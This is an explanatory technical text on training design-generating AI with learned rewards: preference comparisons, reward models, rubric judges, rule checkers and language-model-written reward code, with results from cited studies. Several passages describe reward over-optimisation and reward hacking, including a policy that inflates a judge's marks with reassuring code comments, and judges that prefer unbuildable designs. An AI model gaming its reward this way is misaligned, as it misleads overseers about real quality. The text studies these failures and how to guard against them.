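When two designs have equal scores, each wins half the time, and β describes how noisy the choices are. At β = 1, a design that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%.

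Suppose testers prefer drill handle A to handle B in 8 of 10 comparisons. The odds are 4 to 1, so with β = 1, A's score must be ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than B's. If they prefer B to C in 6 of 10, B's score must be ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than C's. Setting C's score to 0 gives B 0.41 and A 1.79, and the model predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If testers then preferred C to A, no set of scores could reproduce all three results, and the fitted scores would be a compromise that doesn't show the disagreement.

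A policy proposes far more designs than anyone can compare, so researchers train a network, the *reward model*, to score them. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The correction is larger when the network gave the winner a lower chance of winning. At 90%, it is a fifth of what it would be at 50%. RL then trains the policy on the network's scores, people compare some of the new designs, and the cycle repeats.

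Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep RL in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour.

Engineering judgements can take longer to collect. In *BrickBench*, Kulits, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design LEGO models from written prompts and asked 102 people which of two models was better designed. They collected 4,080 answers to rank nine agents, not to train a policy. At 20 seconds per answer, that is about 23 hours of work.

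To save that time, some researchers let a language model make the comparisons. LAPP, a 2025 method for robot movement, learns from a language model's preferences between recordings of a robot's states and actions. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested a version of LAPP on a simulated four-legged robot. For a canter, 70.8% of its performance matched the target pattern, the best of six methods. For a trot, it scored 0.0% on a measure that multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so that complete failure on any one of them gives a zero. The test was harsher than LAPP's normal use because the researchers removed the hand-written reward that usually accompanies the preferences.

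### Over-optimising a learned reward

A learned reward is a proxy, and it is least reliable for designs unlike the ones people compared. A strong search tends to find those designs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen even when the reward looks sound at first. A generator has three possible outputs, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two each appear 49% of the time and the third only 2%. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, which for a drill handle could be a glossy finish.

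Suppose only the third handle is glossy. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Optimisation multiplies each handle's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

| Strength (1/λ) | Share of glossy handles | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
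| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while true quality improves and then collapses.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every output would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained other reward models on its comparisons. They tracked the gold score against the policy's *KL divergence*, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from their starting values. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell.

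Their results left open how the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the candidates, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible designs that suit a given task. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

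In the experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters replaced human judges, and the best achievable gold score grew in proportion to the square root of log M. This held even when noise changed a third of the answers. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Real people may also be less consistent than a model with added noise.

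The formula suggests that K should grow no faster than ln(pM). Picking the best of n designs has a divergence of about ln n − 1 when n is large, so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of useful comparisons. A team with 500 comparisons should be wary of the design a reward model scores highest out of a million. The theory assumes researchers choose the pairs in advance, but comparing designs the policy currently produces may be more efficient.

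Skipping the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows over-optimisation, but also limits how far the designs can improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with human judgements not used in training. An engineer can also run this test during training, and stop when people no longer prefer the newer designs.

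### Marking designs against written criteria

If designers can explain what they look for, they can write it down as a *rubric* that describes what earns a high or low mark on each criterion. *PCFBench* (2026), a test of AI models on optical-fibre design, uses a rubric with six criteria: physical validity, correct quantities, ease of manufacture, improved performance, coherence and the quality of the justification. Two photonics experts marked 120 proposals with it and agreed substantially. However, people cannot mark every design in a training run, because 10,000 designs would take 333 hours at two minutes each. Researchers therefore give the rubric to a language or vision model.

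Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, did this for CAD programs. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{exec}}\,(\lambda_{\text{geom}} R_{\text{geom}} + \lambda_{\text{eval}} R_{\text{eval}}),$$

where $R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it fails, and $R_{\text{geom}}$ is the part's IoU with a reference. For $R_{\text{eval}}$, the language model GPT-4o compares the program with the request and scores how well it carries out the design intent. The prompt calls for severe deductions for two common mistakes, building a feature in the wrong reference frame and giving a dimension to the wrong parameter.

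A human or model judge could penalize errors that barely change IoU. Suppose the reward gives IoU and the judge's mark a weight of 0.5 each. Leaving a small bolt hole out of a cube hardly affects IoU, but if the judge halves its mark for the omission, the reward falls by about a quarter. But if the judge's mark for the same program varies by 0.1 between readings, the reward changes as much as it would if IoU changed by 0.1.

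RL raised the average IoU from 63.9% to 72.3% for requests in everyday language, and from 64.5% to 78.7% for structured specifications. But Niu and colleagues added the whole RL stage at once, so the gain could have come from the geometric reward alone. They measured overlap, surface distance and whether programs ran, none of which directly tests design intent.

### How well model judges agree with people

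Kulits and colleagues found unusually close agreement between model and human judgement. Their vision model compared pairs of LEGO designs in both orders, so that position could not influence the result. Its ranking of nine agents matched the human ranking for 34 of the 36 pairs.

Ranking agents is much easier than ranking single designs. A judge that picks the better design only 60% of the time would still put two agents in the right order about 97% of the time after 100 independent comparisons. But RL uses each design's score, so the judge's errors directly affect the update.

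The study also shows that a judge can prefer models that can't be built. The agents normally had tools that detected colliding parts and unstable structures. Without them, GPT-5.6 Luna produced one valid model in 300 attempts, and its models averaged 156 pairs of colliding parts. But its rating from the judge rose from 898 to 960, which implies that the judge would prefer the models made without the tools in about 59% of comparisons. This wasn't a mistake by the judge, because the researchers checked buildability separately. In training, though, a reward based on that judge alone would favour unbuildable models.

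A checklist has a different weakness, because a design can satisfy it without being good. The best agent met 95% of the yes-or-no requirements taken from the prompts. Yet people familiar with LEGO, shown an agent's model beside a human designer's, identified the human's in 323 of 360 comparisons. Only five people took part, and the paired models showed different subjects, but the gap is large.

Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *VisionQ* (2026) tests judges on the outputs of computer-vision methods. The best judge agreed with experts 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% by chance. Most of that agreement remained when a question about overall preference replaced the question about a single criterion. Marks for "ease of manufacture" and "coherence" may therefore both reflect the same general impression of a design.

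*Enginuity* (2026) compared model judges with one expert on 15 answers about engineering diagrams and found a correlation of 0.67. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.88. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.975 between its model judge and nine engineering students, but the students could see the judge's marks when they gave their opinions, which probably raised the correlation.

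Movement also seems hard to judge. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three models rate videos of trotting robots from 1 to 5. A trot with 86.8% accuracy averaged 4.67, one with 9.8% accuracy averaged 4.61, and LAPP's failed trot still got 3.94.

A policy can also learn to get higher marks from the judge without improving the design. If the judge reads CAD code, reassuring comments might have this effect, so it is safer to remove comments before marking. An engineer should also mark some designs without seeing the model's marks, including several designs for the same task, because training relies on comparisons between them.

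### Turning expert rules into a checking program

Some judgements follow conventions that experts can state exactly. *Codified collaboration* (Haddad and Seibel, 2026) uses *functional decomposition*, an early design step that breaks a product into functions connected by flows of material, energy and information. For a coffee grinder, the functions include feeding in the beans, grinding them and storing the grounds.

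Their program treats each decomposition as a graph built from five types of function. It applies these rules:

- The output must be in a format that the program can read.
- A "store" function has exactly one connection.
- A "guide" or "convert" function has one input and one output.
- An "add" function has two inputs and one output, and a "separate" function has one input and two outputs.
- All the functions must belong to one connected network.

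Haddad and Seibel used GRPO to train a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on groups of ten answers per product, then tested it on 50 products. During training, a program scored each answer. A readable answer earned a basic reward, plus a little for each function and connection. The program subtracted points for broken rules and disconnected pieces, and gave bonuses for a connected network and for one without errors.

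| System | Readable format | Fully connected | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama after imitating 257 checked examples | 98% | 82% | 52% |
| Llama after 100 RL updates | 92% | 76% | 58% |
| Llama after 250 RL updates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with a search procedure | 100% | 44% | 16% |

At 28.8 seconds per update, 250 updates take two hours on one GPU. The main effort is in writing and testing the rules, which takes experts' time. The RL model's answers averaged 19.3 functions, fewer than the 20.9 of the model trained by imitation, even though rewarding size could have encouraged padding.

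Twelve graduate-level raters with training in engineering design then judged decompositions of ten products without knowing who or what had made them. For logic, the RL model averaged 3.32 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for the imitation model and 3.27 for engineering students. GPT-4o scored 3.38 in Haddad and Seibel's table, although they call 3.32 the best automated score. GPT-4o's decompositions had mostly broken the rules in the automatic test. It used a different procedure in that test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the rules and the raters measured different things.

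The rules did not check whether a flow kept its type along a connection, so material could turn into energy between one function and the next. They also did not check for pointless sequences of conversions, or for steps that made no physical sense for the product. A perfect score therefore showed that the graph was well formed, but not that it described a working coffee grinder.

The answers also became more alike. The variety of structures, measured as entropy, fell by more than 3.5 bits over training, equivalent to using about a tenth as many structures. A waffle maker and a convection oven ended up with similar layouts. Haddad and Seibel argue that engineers often want reliable templates, and the logic ratings didn't fall. But the RL model scored 2.57 for creativity, below the students' 2.76. If two different machines get nearly the same diagram, the diagram is also less useful for thinking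 about how they differ.

Haddad and Seibel suggest adding a language model to judge plausibility while keeping the rules as a strict check. They also propose penalising similar answers within a group, which resembles quality-diversity search. They have not yet tested either idea.

### Having a language model write the reward

Sadikoglu and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of practitioners tuned their rewards by hand and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, passes much of this work to a language model. The model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one, gives the model the training results, and asks it to improve the best function. A typical set-up has five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 80 training runs.

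The simulated robots in these studies train quickly, but training with engineering simulations may take longer. If each run took 26 to 70 hours, as most did in the extrusion-die study, 80 runs would take 87 to 233 machine-days.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces wasted effort by keeping a pool of reward terms. For a walking robot, one term might cover speed and another balance. The language model can add, delete or rewrite terms between rounds, and if every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the earlier pool. On simulated tasks, MLREF's average was 25.2% above the next best method for locomotion and 6.6% above it for manipulation, but it came first on only four of the seven locomotion tasks and two of the ten manipulation tasks.

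Language models seem better at proposing reward terms than at weighting them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to propose the terms and Bayesian optimisation to set the weights. It also needs fewer simulations because it discards redundant proposals before training.

ROOT adds a video model that describes how each trained robot's movement differs from the request. The system stores every reward, result and comment in a tree, so the language model can return to an earlier attempt when a change makes things worse. Average accuracy on three gaits was 51.2%. It fell to 10.7% without this history and to 1.9% without the history or the video comments. People preferred ROOT's movements to those from other methods in 51–63% of comparisons, depending on the gait. A trot learned in simulation also worked on a physical robot.

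### Where the specification goes

These systems leave the engineer with less to write, but somebody or something still has to decide which result is better. Eureka and MLREF need a *fitness function* that measures success after each training run. Omitting noise or wear from it does the same harm as omitting them from a reward. A fitness function is still easier to write than a full reward because it doesn't have to guide the learning.

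Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, try to remove the fitness function as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, derives measures of success from a written description of the machine and the task, and builds three evaluators that vote on the best reward. Over ten runs on each of five tasks, the average result was worse than with the simulator's default reward, as it was with Eureka. The best run often beat the default, but the researchers identified it using measures they had written themselves. Without those measures, a user would have had no reliable way to choose among the ten candidates.

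In ROOT, the specification consists of the description and the video model's comments. For example, the description of a trot states which pairs of legs should move together, which is a large part of the answer. A request for a "sturdy, easily repaired pump" gives much less guidance. The language model might interpret "easily repaired" as having few screws, and a video of the pump running would not show the mistake.

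Engineers still have to specify the goal, but judging behaviour often makes this easier, because people are usually better at noticing that a robot is dragging its back legs than at anticipating it when they write a formula. Reward code is also readable, so an engineer can find the term that counts screws and replace it. Feedback helps less when it comes from another model, because any faults that model misses stay in the reward.

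### Choosing a method

| What the team has | Method to try first | Main cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can compare designs but not explain why | Comparisons | People's time | Whether people prefer the newest designs |
| Criteria that a picture or text can show | Rubric with a model judge | At least one model call per design | Agreement with engineers on single designs |
| Conventions that experts apply in the same way | Checking program | Experts' time to write rules | Valid designs that an expert would reject |
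| A clear test of success, but no reward that guides learning | Reward code from a language model | Dozens of training runs | A measure that the system never used |

A checking program can first reject anything that won't run, fit together or stand up, and a judge or reward model can then score the rest. Niu and colleagues arrange their reward this way, and the unbuildable LEGO models show why the strict check should come first. Like any automated test, the checker may contain loopholes, so an engineer should try to exploit it before training.

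### Leaving the final choice to a designer

A team can also use these rewards only to produce a shortlist, and have a designer choose from it. Reviewing six finalists for ten minutes each takes an hour, and the designer can look at them far more closely than anyone could during training. As with a fast proxy, the reward only has to get a good design onto the shortlist. The designer may also know things that nobody thought to write down, such as which supplier delivers late. Haddad and Seibel cite research finding that designers who use generative tools still frame the problem, adjust the constraints and interpret the results.

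The designer can only choose from the candidates the search provides, and RL tends to produce similar designs. If one candidate in ten is good, six independent candidates have a 47% chance of including at least one good one. If the six are near-copies, the chance stays close to 10%. The shortlist should therefore come from different kinds of design or from separate training runs, rather than only from the top of the ranking.

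Designers also can't see stress or fatigue in a picture, and an attractive drawing may sway them as easily as it sways a vision model. They should therefore see each option's measured results, with any failed checks clearly marked. If a trusted measurement already covers everything that matters, as it may for a small circuit with a fixed specification, asking for a designer's preference adds delay and possibly error.

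This division of work is supported more by argument than by experiment. Raters in the LEGO and robot studies compared designs to evaluate the systems, but nobody tested whether a designer's choice from a shortlist outperforms the highest-scoring design. A company could test this by building both designs and measuring how they perform.
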